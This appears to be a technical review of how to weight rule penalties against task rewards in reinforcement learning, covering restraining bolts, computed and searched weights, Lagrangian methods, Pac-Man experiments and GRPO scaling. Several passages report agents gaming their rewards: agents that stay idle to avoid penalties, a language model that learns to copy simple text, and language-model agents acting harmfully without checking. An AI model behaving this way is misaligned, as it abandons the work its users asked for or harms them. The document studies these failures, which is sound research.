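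Kazemi and colleagues combine a rule with a task under average reward, for rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can break, such as "return to the market again and again". This excludes "never take wood", because taking one load breaks that rule permanently. Their agent can reset the rule's automaton at any time for a penalty, which must be large enough to stop it from resetting forever. Their proof requires a penalty of 1/p, where p is a lower bound on how often a policy resets if it never stops resetting. This penalty again depends on the environment's probabilities.

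The reward machine puts the rule ahead of the task by switching at random moments into a second mode, where every reward is lower than the lowest reward in the ordinary mode. The agent leaves the second mode by taking a step that counts towards the rule. It therefore spends most of its time on the task and returns to the rule whenever the second mode begins.

Strict priority can require unlimited memory even in a simple case. Suppose the merchant must visit a shrine infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 per step only while away from it. A merchant that leaves a fixed gap of k rewarded steps between visits averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for k = 98. Letting the gaps grow forever brings the average to 1 and still satisfies the rule, but the merchant must count ever longer gaps. Kazemi and colleagues' method gets within any chosen distance of the best average with finite memory. In their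 experiments on endless tasks without resets to a starting state, average-reward learning reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

### Discounting only at some states

A designer can also keep discounting but apply different factors in different states. In a method by Bozkurt and colleagues, which Alur and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper, the agent receives 1 − γ₁ whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, and the factor γ₁ applies there. Everywhere else the reward is 0 and a higher factor γ₂ applies. If γ₂ is very close to 1, a run that keeps returning to accepting states earns about

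(1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1,

even if the visits are far apart. An ordinary learning algorithm with one discount factor can handle this, because the simulator can imitate heavier discounting by ending the run at random with the right probability and scaling the rewards to match.

For suitable discount factors, the policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the rule, but how close to 1 the factors must be again depends on the transition probabilities. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticize earlier work for mostly proving only that suitable values exist, or for giving needlessly strict bounds on them. Their method counts visits to accepting states and uses a more general reward, and their analysis ties the choice of values more closely to the environment.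 Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, proves that there is an upper limit on the rewards and a discount factor for which the policy with the highest reward is also the most likely to satisfy the rule.

Separate discount factors help little with a plain prohibition. Under "never take wood", the automaton is in its accepting state on every step until the violation, so γ₁ applies throughout. In Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, a merchant that takes wood after n lawful steps has earned 1 − γ₁ⁿ, exactly as under ordinary discounting, and γ₁ has to approach 1 before late violations noticeably reduce the reward. The merchant can also earn a high reward and still break the rule. Shao and Kwiatkowska therefore run each learned policy through the model checker PRISM, which directly computes the probability that the policy satisfies the rule.

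## How can the weights be computed, searched for or learned?

No penalty is large enough for every environment, so the designer has to fit the weights to the environment where the agent will work. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues did this by trial and error. Other methods compute the weights from a complete model of the environment, search for them by training hundreds of agents, or adjust them while the agent learns. An agent doesn't need weights if it never adds the constraint rewards to the task reward.

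### Computing the smallest weights

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* introduced ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer ranks the rules by importance, and a program computes the smallest penalties that make the agent respect that ranking.

The program uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each rule as a separate objective. Each policy then has a task value and a discounted violation count for each rule, instead of a single total. In the forbidden-field example, the short cut has the values (65.61, 0.81) and the lawful road has (43.05, 0).

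Next, the program uses convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) to find the policies that would be optimal under at least one choice of weights. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the highest value the agent can obtain from there, and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that can follow. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of value lists for each state. For each action in a state, it discounts the sets of the possible next states, combines them in proportion to their probabilities and adds the rewards of the current step. It then merges the results for all actions and keeps only the lists that are best for some choice of weights.

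From the remaining policies, the program picks the one that strict priority would choose. This policy, c, has the lowest violation count for the top rule, then the lowest count for the next rule that is compatible with that, and so on down to the task. A linear program then finds the weights:

minimise w₁ + … + wₘ, subject to

V(c) − Σ wᵢNᵢ(c) ≥ V(π) − Σ wᵢNᵢ(π) + ε for every other remaining policy π.

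The small margin ε rules out ties. The forbidden field gives a single constraint, which with ε = 0.1 is 43.05 ≥ 65.61 − 0.81w + 0.1, so w comes to 27.98, just above the threshold. If the agent can start in several states, the constraints must hold for each of them.

The paper proves that every optimal policy under the computed weights follows the ranking. This guarantee covers only the modelled environment and only an agent that has learned an optimal policy.

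Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed the underlying idea. In 2021 they gave an agent an ethical objective alongside its ordinary one, and used the same two tools to find the smallest weight that made the agent's best policy ethical. In 2023 they extended the method to several values ranked by priority. They wrote the ethical rewards by hand, whereas an ordered bolt derives them from the formulas.

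The method needs every transition probability and task reward, and the computation can become enormous. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some choice of weights. A map with 100 squares, four actions and two rules with two-state automata has 400 extended states, and so more than 10²⁴⁰ deterministic policies. Usually far fewer policies are optimal for some choice of weights, and the program can skip states that the agent never reaches. Even so, computing the weights for two conflicting rules in the merchant's world took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. The paper's other examples ran on a machine with 16 GB.

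The program has to identify the prioritised policy before it can compute the weights, so a designer who wants only that policy doesn't need them. The weights become useful when the rules change. To suspend a rule, the designer sets its weight to zero and, if necessary, solves the linear program again without repeating the value iteration. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each rule, so it can ignore a rule without retraining. But those estimates are accurate only if the agent keeps following its old policy. Choosing actions by the reweighted estimates may therefore fall short of the best policy under the new rules, though it does at least as well as the old one.

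### Hand-set and computed weights

The penalties that Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand for the merchant's rules in 2024 can be compared with those the program computed a year later.

| Rule | Set by hand | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 5 | 2.9 |
| Give up the goods when attacked there | 120 | 67.7 |
| Take no wood | 100 | 88.1 |
| Reach the market by sundown | 50, as the only rule | 15.5, with a weight of 57.5 on staying out of danger |

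For the two rules about danger, the penalties set by trial and error are 1.7 and 1.8 times the computed ones, which are the smallest weights. Both pairs of penalties produced the same behaviour. Nobody could have known without the computation how close the hand-set penalties were to the smallest weights. The sundown figures are not comparable, because in 2024 the merchant had no rule about danger and could not turn back.

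Reaching the market by sundown has a higher priority than avoiding danger, yet its computed weight is little more than a quarter as large. The only way to the market leads through one dangerous area, so, as Robohub's article explains, the merchant should enter that area but avoid the next one, where there is more to collect. An invented version of the problem without discounting shows where the weights come from.

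| Option | Task reward | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Take the safer route | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the richer route | 95 | 0 | 2 |

The richer route earns 55 more than the safer one, so the danger penalty has to exceed 55. At a danger penalty of 55, the safer route totals −15, so a deadline penalty just above 15 is enough to make the merchant leave the house. The deadline penalty can be smaller because trade already gives the merchant a reason to go to market and the penalty only has to make up the shortfall, whereas nothing but the danger penalty discourages a visit to the second dangerous area.

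These weights reproduce the ranking on this map only, and making them larger is not always safe. If the designer doubles both, to 30 and 110, the safer route totals −70 and staying near home totals −30, so the merchant stays home and breaks the more important rule. With a single rule, every penalty above the threshold gives the same best policies, but conflicting rules also need the right balance between their penalties. A designer who wants a safety margin here has to raise the deadline penalty by at least as many points as the danger penalty. The published weights probably have the same weakness, since entering a dangerous area carries a penalty of 57.5 and missing the deadline once carries only 15.5.

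In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pac-Man when they ranked a rule to eat a ghost early in the game above a rule against eating ghosts. Too high a penalty on the lower-ranked rule could lead to more violations of the higher-ranked one.

### Searching by training many agents

Pac-Man has far too many states for convex hull value iteration. Neufeld and colleagues therefore treated the penalties as hyperparameters, settings that a designer fixes before training begins, and searched for good values with a program called Optuna. For each set of rules, the search repeats four steps:

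1. Optuna proposes a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each rule.
2. Five agents learn the game from scratch with these penalties.
3. Each agent plays 1,000 games, and a scoring function turns the average game score and violation counts into one number.
4. Optuna compares the penalties that have done well so far with those that have done badly, and uses the comparison to choose the next proposal.

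After 100 rounds, the designer keeps the penalties that scored highest. The best of 100 noisy results is probably due partly to luck, so Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 agents with the chosen penalties and reported the new agents' performance.

The scoring function is

ζ = (average game score / highest possible score) + Σ bᵏ · (1 − violations / most possible violations).

The sum runs over the rules, k is higher for a more important rule, and b sets how strongly the ranking counts. The search used b = 10.

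This function contains its own weight. Under the single rule against eating ghosts, Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts a game, so each ghost eaten lowers ζ by 10/4 = 2.5. The highest possible score is 1,795, so eating a ghost counts as much as losing about 4,490 points. If agents learned perfectly and did not discount future rewards, the designer could set the penalty to 4,490 and skip the search, because maximising the summed reward would then maximise ζ. Real agents learn imperfectly, and the search returned a much smaller penalty of 1,637. The designer still has to decide how much a violation matters, and the search finds a penalty that leads a particular learning algorithm to behaviour that reflects that decision.

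The search needs only a simulator and the violation formulas, not transition probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen penalty is the smallest adequate one, or even that it lies above the threshold. Neufeld and colleagues note that any policy learned with a normative bolt is optimal for some choice of weights, but that is true only if training reaches an optimum. The test games give statistical evidence instead. If all five agents played 1,000 games each without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one game in 1,700, at the 95% confidence level.

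It also takes a lot of computing. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so training the 500 agents for a rule set that needs this many steps takes about 2,500 core-hours. The exact method took 2.5 hours on its hardest case, but in a much smaller world.

Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant's world, where they could check it against the linear program. The search found different penalties but led to the same policy.

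### Estimating the penalty from the agent's own values

A single agent can also adjust its penalty while it learns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2023) propose an algorithm for this, based on their formula for the Minmax penalty. The formula uses the environment's diameter D and controllability C, both hard to measure from experience. But C is 1 in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal, and the rest of the formula, (R_min − R_max)D, is the difference between the lowest and highest possible returns. The algorithm replaces these returns with the lowest and highest values that the agent has estimated so far.

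The agent keeps four running records, all starting at 0: the lowest and highest reward it has received, and the lowest and highest value it has estimated for any state. After each step it updates them and sets the reward for a violation to

min(R_min, V_min − V_max).

When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives this amount in place of the environment's reward and learns from it in the usual way. This works with any learning algorithm that estimates state values.

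The estimates include the effect of earlier penalties, so one increase in the penalty can cause another. Suppose the highest estimate is 1, and in the worst state the agent cannot reduce the chance of a violation below 50% and has no other reward to earn. The penalty P then settles at 2, the solution of P = 1 + 0.5P. If the unavoidable chance is 90%, it settles at 10. If a violation is certain from some state, the equation has no solution, and P keeps growing as long as the agent keeps returning to that state.

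Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this growth to make up for leaving C out when the environment involves chance, but it doesn't always happen. Suppose a merchant can choose between two roads. One earns 1 but carries a 1% chance of running someone over, which ends the run with no reward except the penalty. The other is safe and earns 0.5. The penalty has to exceed 49 to make the safe road the better choice, since 0.99 − 0.01 × 49 = 0.5. But the merchant's estimates range only from 0 to 1, so the algorithm sets the penalty at 1, which makes the dangerous road worth 0.98. An accident slightly lowers the merchant's estimate for that road, but the estimate for the crossroads never drops below 0 because the safe road is always available. The penalty therefore stays at 1, and the merchant keeps taking the dangerous road. The full formula, with C = 0.01, would have set the penalty at 100.

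The algorithm also inherits the formula's conditions: no discounting, and a run that ends at the first violation.

### Raising the penalty while violations persist

Another way to adjust the penalty is to respond to the violations themselves. After each batch of runs, the training program measures the violation count N and updates the weight:

w ← max(0, w + η(N − d)).

Here d is the number of violations the designer allows, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while the agent's violations exceed d and falls while they are below it. A weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* uses one.

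In the forbidden field, suppose that d = 0, η = 1, the weight starts at 0 and the merchant relearns its best policy after every update. Each update adds 0.81 while the merchant still takes the short cut. After 35 updates the weight is 28.35, just above the threshold of 27.86. The merchant then switches to the lawful road, N drops to 0 and the weight stops rising. The method finds an adequate weight without any prior knowledge of the environment.

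With a positive limit of d = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.1 at every update while the merchant obeys, until the short cut is the better choice again. The merchant then switches between the two routes and takes the short cut about 12% of the time, which gives an average count of 0.1. The method therefore enforces a positive limit only on average, so a hard constraint requires d = 0.

With d = 0, however, the weight never stops rising if some violations are unavoidable. This is especially harmful when rules conflict. In the invented example with three options, no policy both meets the deadline and avoids every dangerous area. Both penalties rise without limit, and the merchant eventually alternates between staying home and taking the safer route, so it misses half its deadlines. The updates don't depend on which rule matters more. Allowing one dangerous area per run would solve the problem, because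 only the richer route would then raise the danger penalty. But the designer has to know that one visit is unavoidable to set that limit.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested TRPO-Lagrangian, an existing method with an adaptive multiplier, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. With the cost limit set to 0, the robot still collided relatively often. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of raising reward and lowering cost at the same time. Ending each episode at the first collision may also have contributed, because it kept the measured cost per episode low, so the multiplier may have risen slowly.

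### Ordering the rewards instead of adding them

The agent needs a weight only because a restraining bolt adds its own rewards to the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tests an agent that learns two separate value estimates for each action, one for penalties and one for the task. The agent finds the actions with the lowest expected penalty and, from those, chooses the one with the highest task estimate.

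The size of the penalty then makes no difference. Multiplying the penalty by 1,000 multiplies every penalty estimate by 1,000, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Neufeld proves that the most compliant policies are the same for every negative penalty, and uses −1 from then on. Neufeld's system uses a theorem prover to decide which actions violate a rule, but the same selection would work with violations recorded by a bolt's automata.

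Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes the procedure for any number of ranked objectives. The agent narrows down its actions once for each objective, starting with the most important. Each objective except the last has a threshold, and the agent treats all estimates above the threshold as equal. A threshold of 0 gives strict priority because no sum of penalties can exceed it. A lower threshold prevents tiny differences in the estimates from overriding the task, but it makes the size of the penalty matter again. For example, a threshold of −0.05 allows a discounted violation count of 0.05 if the penalty is 1, but only 0.005 if the penalty is 10.

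The task estimates must also assume that the agent will keep obeying. Suppose one road leads only to a forbidden tree with wood worth 100, and another leads to ore worth 50. Taking either road is lawful, so both pass the test for penalties. If the merchant learned its task estimates as though no rule existed, it expects 100 from the first road and takes it. At the tree, the rule stops it from extracting anything, so it earns nothing instead of 50. The merchant would choose correctly if it valued each road by the actions it will be allowed to take there. Neufeld's 2022 proof does not address how the agent learns these estimates.

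The 2022 method also gives the same penalty to every forbidden action. This is a problem for duties that arise only once the agent has broken another rule, such as the merchant's duty to give up its goods in a dangerous area. If every available action breaks some rule, the agent has no reason to prefer the least bad one. Neufeld's 2024 paper proposes counting how many violations each action involves, so that the agent can tell forbidden actions apart.

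In the 2022 experiments, an agent with separate estimates and an agent with a weighted sum learned the same policy on a small Pac-Man grid. Each ate an average of 0.142 ghosts a game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without the rule. When Neufeld added a filter that blocked forbidden moves during play, the average fell to 0.001, so Pac-Man could almost always have avoided eating the ghost. Neither agent had learned the most compliant policy, although both methods lead to it in theory.

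Separate estimates are also harder to use with neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues returned to a single summed reward for their 2026 agents because, as far as they knew, the standard deep reinforcement learning software did not support multiple objectives.

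## What do experiments show about the size of the penalty?

In theory, an agent under a single rule has the same best policies at every penalty above the threshold. In training, a larger penalty usually reduces violations, but it often slows learning of the task, and some training methods cancel most of the increase in the penalty.

### One rule in Pac-Man

In their 2026 Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues used a maze of 5 × 18 squares with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Each power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while. Pac-Man earns 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 1 point with every step and 500 if a ghost catches him. For each setting, 20 agents learned the game independently and then played 10,000 games each.

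| Rule | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The whole drop in score comes from the ghosts the agent no longer eats. The highest possible score is 1,795 with four ghosts and 995 without any. DQN went from 83% of the maximum with ghosts to 87% of the maximum without them, and it won more games. A penalty of 1,637 therefore did no visible harm to the rest of its play.

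During the search for that penalty, violations and score both fell as the penalty rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts above the threshold. The exact value of 1,637 matters little, because other penalties in the flat range do about as well. The search went no higher than 5,000, about five times the best score without ghosts, so it doesn't show whether a much larger penalty would disrupt learning.

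The penalties compare well with two methods that use a logic-based planner to make the agent follow the rule. Agents using those methods ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts a game. When the rule allowed blue ghosts, the agent with the better planner ate 0.03 forbidden ghosts a game, compared with 0.05 for DQN and 0.02 for PPO. The planners need an abstract model of the game, which a bolt doesn't, but the agents with bolts had more training.

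### Two conflicting rules

Neufeld and colleagues then added a more important rule, that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best policy under both rules is to eat exactly one ghost, early. They used the search to set the two penalties by training PPO agents, then trained DQN agents with the same penalties.

| Algorithm | Missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
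|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.6% of games | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| DQN | 40.6% of games | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

DQN ate a ghost in at most 9% of its games and missed the deadline in 41%, so in at least half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. It avoided both penalties in those games because it made so little progress, whether it dawdled or was caught early.

Both algorithms faced the same game and the same penalties, so the penalties alone can't explain the gap. DQN had also done much worse than PPO on these rules in preliminary trials with hand-set penalties. But nobody searched for penalties that suit DQN here, and other results suggest that doing so might have helped. With a third rule, which makes Pac-Man give up a turn after eating a ghost, and a new set of penalties, DQN won 77% of its games.

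Neufeld and colleagues found clearer evidence in the version that permits eating blue ghosts, where they tested two sets of penalties. Switching to the second set cut DQN's missed deadlines from 17% of games to 8%, and the forbidden ghosts it ate from 0.21 a game to 0.05. For PPO, the same switch raised missed deadlines from 4.8% to 6.8% and lowered forbidden ghosts eaten only from 0.40 to 0.34. A good set of penalties therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the environment.

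Under the single rule against eating ghosts, agents that learned from screen images ate even fewer ghosts than the others, at 0.0009 a game. With the two conflicting rules, training on images failed to produce a good policy. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this is because the penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, so the agent struggles to connect it with its earlier chances to eat one.

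### Safer behaviour, slower learning

Earlier experiments found that a large penalty slows training. In a small grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had an agent walk to a goal worth 1 while avoiding lava, with a reward of −0.1 per step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. They varied the reward for touching lava from −5 to 0. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, while those trained with large ones took longer to converge. Their algorithm for estimating the penalty balanced avoiding lava and converging quickly well, and it produced larger penalties when random actions were more common. They plot learning times on a normalised scale, so the size of the slowdown isn't clear.

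Their second test was the robot task mentioned earlier, from the Safety Gym collection, in which a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Over 10 runs, the baseline collided often. Replacing the −1 with the estimated penalty sharply reduced collisions. This is good evidence that a penalty of −1 was too small, since the learning algorithm was otherwise the same. The robot earned less reward, partly because the task rewards movement towards the goal and the safer routes were longer. TRPO-Lagrangian and a second method with explicit constraints did about as badly as plain TRPO.

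Thomas and colleagues tested their formula on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. An episode ends if the robot falls over or, for one robot, if its head touches the ground. Averaged over five runs, their agent matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning methods with far fewer violations. It also learned a model of its environment, which the other methods did not, so the penalty can't explain all of the difference. The fairer comparison is with the same agent at C = 0, which learned about as quickly but had more violations. When they set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

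These counts cover violations during training, whereas the Pac-Man figures come from trained agents. A large penalty can lower the training count simply by making the agent explore less.

Shah and colleagues varied the multiplier λ on the rule's reward in FlatWorld, a flat area with coloured regions. The rule requires the agent to visit the red, green and yellow regions repeatedly and never enter blue ones. The agent earns task reward in small purple regions.

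| λ | Completed rounds of the three colours | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The agent starts to follow the rule when λ is between 200 and 300, and it loses nearly half of its task reward. Raising λ further changes little, much like the plateau in Pac-Man.

This worked only because Shah and colleagues also gave partial reward for each step towards completing a round. Without the partial reward, the agent never completed a round in any of their three environments, even at the best λ they tried. When there was no task reward competing with the rule's reward, it sometimes completed a round in two of the three. Increasing λ doesn't help an agent that almost never receives the rule's reward, because λ is multiplying a reward that is almost always zero.

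A more recent paper, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compares soft actor-critic agents with fixed penalties of 1 and 1,000. In one task, the agent steers a vehicle along a weaving path that leaves its lane. In the other, it flies a quadrotor around a loop that rises above a height limit. Ten agents per setting ran 1,000 test episodes each.

| Task | Penalty | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
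|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

Some error is unavoidable because the target path breaks the rule. But the paper's own method, which corrects unsafe actions before they take effect, kept every episode safe with errors of only 0.53 m and 0.59 m, so the agents with the large penalty missed much better safe policies. The algorithm may be part of the reason, since *Viability of Future Actions* shows that agents with an incentive to act randomly, as in soft actor-critic, tend to keep a safe distance from the limits. Even so, the fixed penalty of 1,000 was far safer than two methods that adapt to a constraint, which kept only 30% to 70% of episodes safe.

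### The same penalty on different tasks

Thomas and colleagues also had to tune the rival methods, choosing among multipliers of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For one of them, the best multiplier was 1,000 on two of the robots and 1 on the other two.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) found similar variation among agents that had a safeguard to replace unsafe actions and were penalized for triggering it. On two tasks, every penalty factor led to stable learning. A quadrotor needed a high factor, while a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal went best with a low one. The safeguard enforced the rule regardless of the penalty, so the penalty only had to help the agent learn. Normally, a conflict between task and rule calls for a larger penalty.

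Some tasks may have no suitable penalty. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. This multiplier differed between environments, and in CarGoal, where a simulated car drives to a goal, even 0.3 reduced the return to below the 75% threshold.

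Part of the variation in coefficients comes from differences in units. When *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) lowered the cost of stepping into a hole to 2, similar behaviour required a larger coefficient. The agent responds to the coefficient multiplied by the cost, so a published coefficient means little without the scale of the costs and of the task reward.

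### Why rare, large penalties slow learning

Suppose an action has a probability ε of incurring a penalty w. The penalty has mean εw and standard deviation w√(ε(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, so an agent needs many trials to estimate the mean well.

This doesn't necessarily make the rule harder to learn. In the merchant's earlier choice, the safe road is worth 0.5, and the dangerous one gives a reward of 1 unless there is an accident, which has a 1% chance. With a penalty of 60, just above the threshold of 49, the dangerous road is worth 0.39. If the merchant already knows what the safe road is worth, it needs about 12,200 trips on the dangerous one before the difference exceeds two standard errors. With a penalty of 1,000 it needs only about 440, because raising the penalty increases the difference faster than the noise.

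The noise causes problems when the merchant has to choose between actions that carry the same risk. Suppose two roads both have a 1% chance of an accident, but one gives a reward of 1 and the other 2, so the merchant should take the second. With a penalty of 60, the merchant needs about 300 trips on each road to detect the difference by the same standard. With a penalty of 1,000, it needs about 81,000. The number of trips grows roughly with the square of the penalty, even though the penalty doesn't change the difference between the roads.

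In the experiments, agents with large penalties learned to be safe but were slow or poor at the task. A neural network can make this problem worse because it uses the same parameters for many states, so a large correction after one accident also lowers the estimates for similar but harmless situations.

### Learning to do nothing

An agent that is still clumsy may settle for doing nothing if that incurs no penalty, like the parked car described earlier.

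*RLVP* (2026), on training with penalties that a program can check, includes the extreme case in which agents received penalties but no reward for the outcome. These agents ended with zero success in every run. Doing nothing is the best policy under such a reward, so the result is little help in judging how large a penalty can safely be alongside a task reward. The paper's other findings are more useful to a designer. Agents learned more slowly and less stably without a credit for fulfilling the rule, and a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour helped ensure that they came across it at all.

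*RLVP* also recommends penalising an agent only for what it does, never for what it fails to do. This is impossible for norms that are broken by failing to act, such as a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. That duty was one of the two rules under which DQN hardly played.

*RLNVR* (2025) describes a similar failure in a language model. Penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and empty answers could apply to the same answer, and together they outweighed typical rewards of 0.1 to 0.8. The model learned to copy simple text, which risked fewer penalties than writing something new. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance between penalties and rewards.

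The paper concludes that the penalties on one answer should never total more than half a typical reward. Its own repaired system exceeds that limit, with a maximum total of 0.85. Applied generally, the limit would also make many constraints ineffective. For example, if crossing the forbidden field violates the constraint only one time in ten, the merchant gives up a short cut to goods worth 100 only when the penalty is more than 278.6.

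### Clipping and normalisation

Training software often rescales rewards to keep learning stable, which can change the weight of a penalty without the designer noticing. The original DQN agents for Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man, clipping would reduce the rewards for a food pellet, a ghost and a victory all to 1. The reward for eating a forbidden ghost, 200 points minus a penalty of 1,637, would become −1, the same as the normal reward for stepping into an empty square.

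The same Atari agents also clipped the learning error, the gap between an estimated value and the one observed. This is harder to spot because the rewards themselves stay intact. Suppose that an action incurs a penalty of 1,637 with probability 1% and otherwise earns 0. Its true value is −16.37. With errors clipped to between −1 and 1, the estimate stops moving at the value v where the upward and downward corrections balance:

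0.99 × (0 − v) = 0.01 × 1,

which gives v ≈ −0.01. Making the penalty ten times larger wouldn't change this estimate. A violation that follows with certainty from an action escapes the problem, but the agent needs many updates to learn its full cost.

Dividing all rewards by one constant is safer, since it preserves the ratio of penalty to task reward. With soft actor-critic, however, a huge penalty can make the constant so large that the task rewards become small next to the algorithm's bonus for random actions.

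Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has no single constant. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

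Suppose an agent can delete files at once, for a reward of 1, or check them first, for 0.9. Deleting at once goes wrong 5% of the time and then earns −5. Checking is better on average, at 0.9 against 0.70. Now take groups of eight attempts in which one checks and seven don't:

- In 70% of groups nothing goes wrong. The attempt that checked has the lowest reward, by 0.1, and GRPO gives it a score of −2.65.
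- If one attempt goes wrong, that attempt gets −2.65 and the one that checked gets 0.33.

Checking scores about −1.7 on average, so training discourages it. Raising the penalty from 5 to 40 doesn't change that average, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested larger penalties on three language models, using tasks that occasionally contain a hidden hazard. They multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8 and measured how often the agent did harm when the hazard was present.

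| Model | Before training | GRPO | Penalty × 4 | Penalty × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

Even at eight times the original penalty, every model did more harm than before training. The original penalties were too small even before GRPO's scaling, because acting without a check had the higher average reward. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the scaling from the effect of a penalty that was still too small. Dong and colleagues got better results by keeping the scaling and giving exponentially more weight to the worst attempts in each group. Harm then fell to 66.5%, 81.6% and 56.9% for the three models, each below its level before training.

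The same scaling can also make a tiny penalty have a large effect. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), agents received a task reward minus a weighted penalty for touching lava. When GRPO scaled the sum, even the smallest weight tested, 0.01, almost eliminated visits to the lava, and larger weights reduced them little further. This is probably because the scaling magnifies small differences when all attempts in a group earn nearly the same task reward. Scaling the task reward and the penalty separately, before weighting and adding them, made the agents' behaviour depend on the weights again. With a second penalty, for example, agents trained this way touched lava more often at weights up to 0.5.

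## Should the rule always outrank the task?

The threshold weight is the right target only if the designer thinks that no amount of task reward can justify an avoidable violation. Other designers use "constraint" to mean a rule that the agent may break for enough task reward, or a limit on how often the agent may break a rule. The right weight depends on which meaning the designer intends, and in general no fixed weight can enforce a limit on frequency.

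### Compliance that is not for sale

The best argument for strict priority is that if breaking a rule carries only a finite penalty, anyone who controls the task reward can raise it enough to outweigh that penalty. A rise in fares can make illegal stops worthwhile for the self-driving taxi, even though nobody has decided that the rule matters less. Under strict priority, higher fares would not make the taxi more willing to stop illegally.

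A second argument concerns accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement but can look like routine tuning. A language model that should never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few to be slightly more helpful, without anyone stating that trade-off. However, this argument supports any stated limit, not only zero.

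Strict priority requires either ranked rewards or a weight above the threshold. If the designer uses a weight, they have to check it again whenever the task or environment changes.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues object in their 2026 paper that strict priority can make an agent useless. Suppose a self-driving car's most important rule is to avoid collisions. Staying in the garage is the only way to avoid all risk of one, so the car ignores its user and stays parked, like the idle merchant. It would also ignore every less important rule that required it to move.

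Some invented numbers show how a graded trade-off differs.

| Choice | Task value | Collision risk | Total at w = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 8 | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0 |

Any weight between about 2.2 million and 80 million makes slow driving the best choice. Strict priority requires a weight above 80 million, which keeps the car at home.

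Moral philosophers have the same dispute about theories in which some reasons always outweigh others. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such theories struggle when it is uncertain whether a reason applies. Counting every small risk makes the theory absurdly demanding, while counting only certainties means it hardly ever applies. Setting a cut-off between the two leads to paradoxes. For example, if the car may ignore risks below 1 in a million, it may make either of two trips that each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million, but not both. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that priority theories can give satisfactory guidance under risk.

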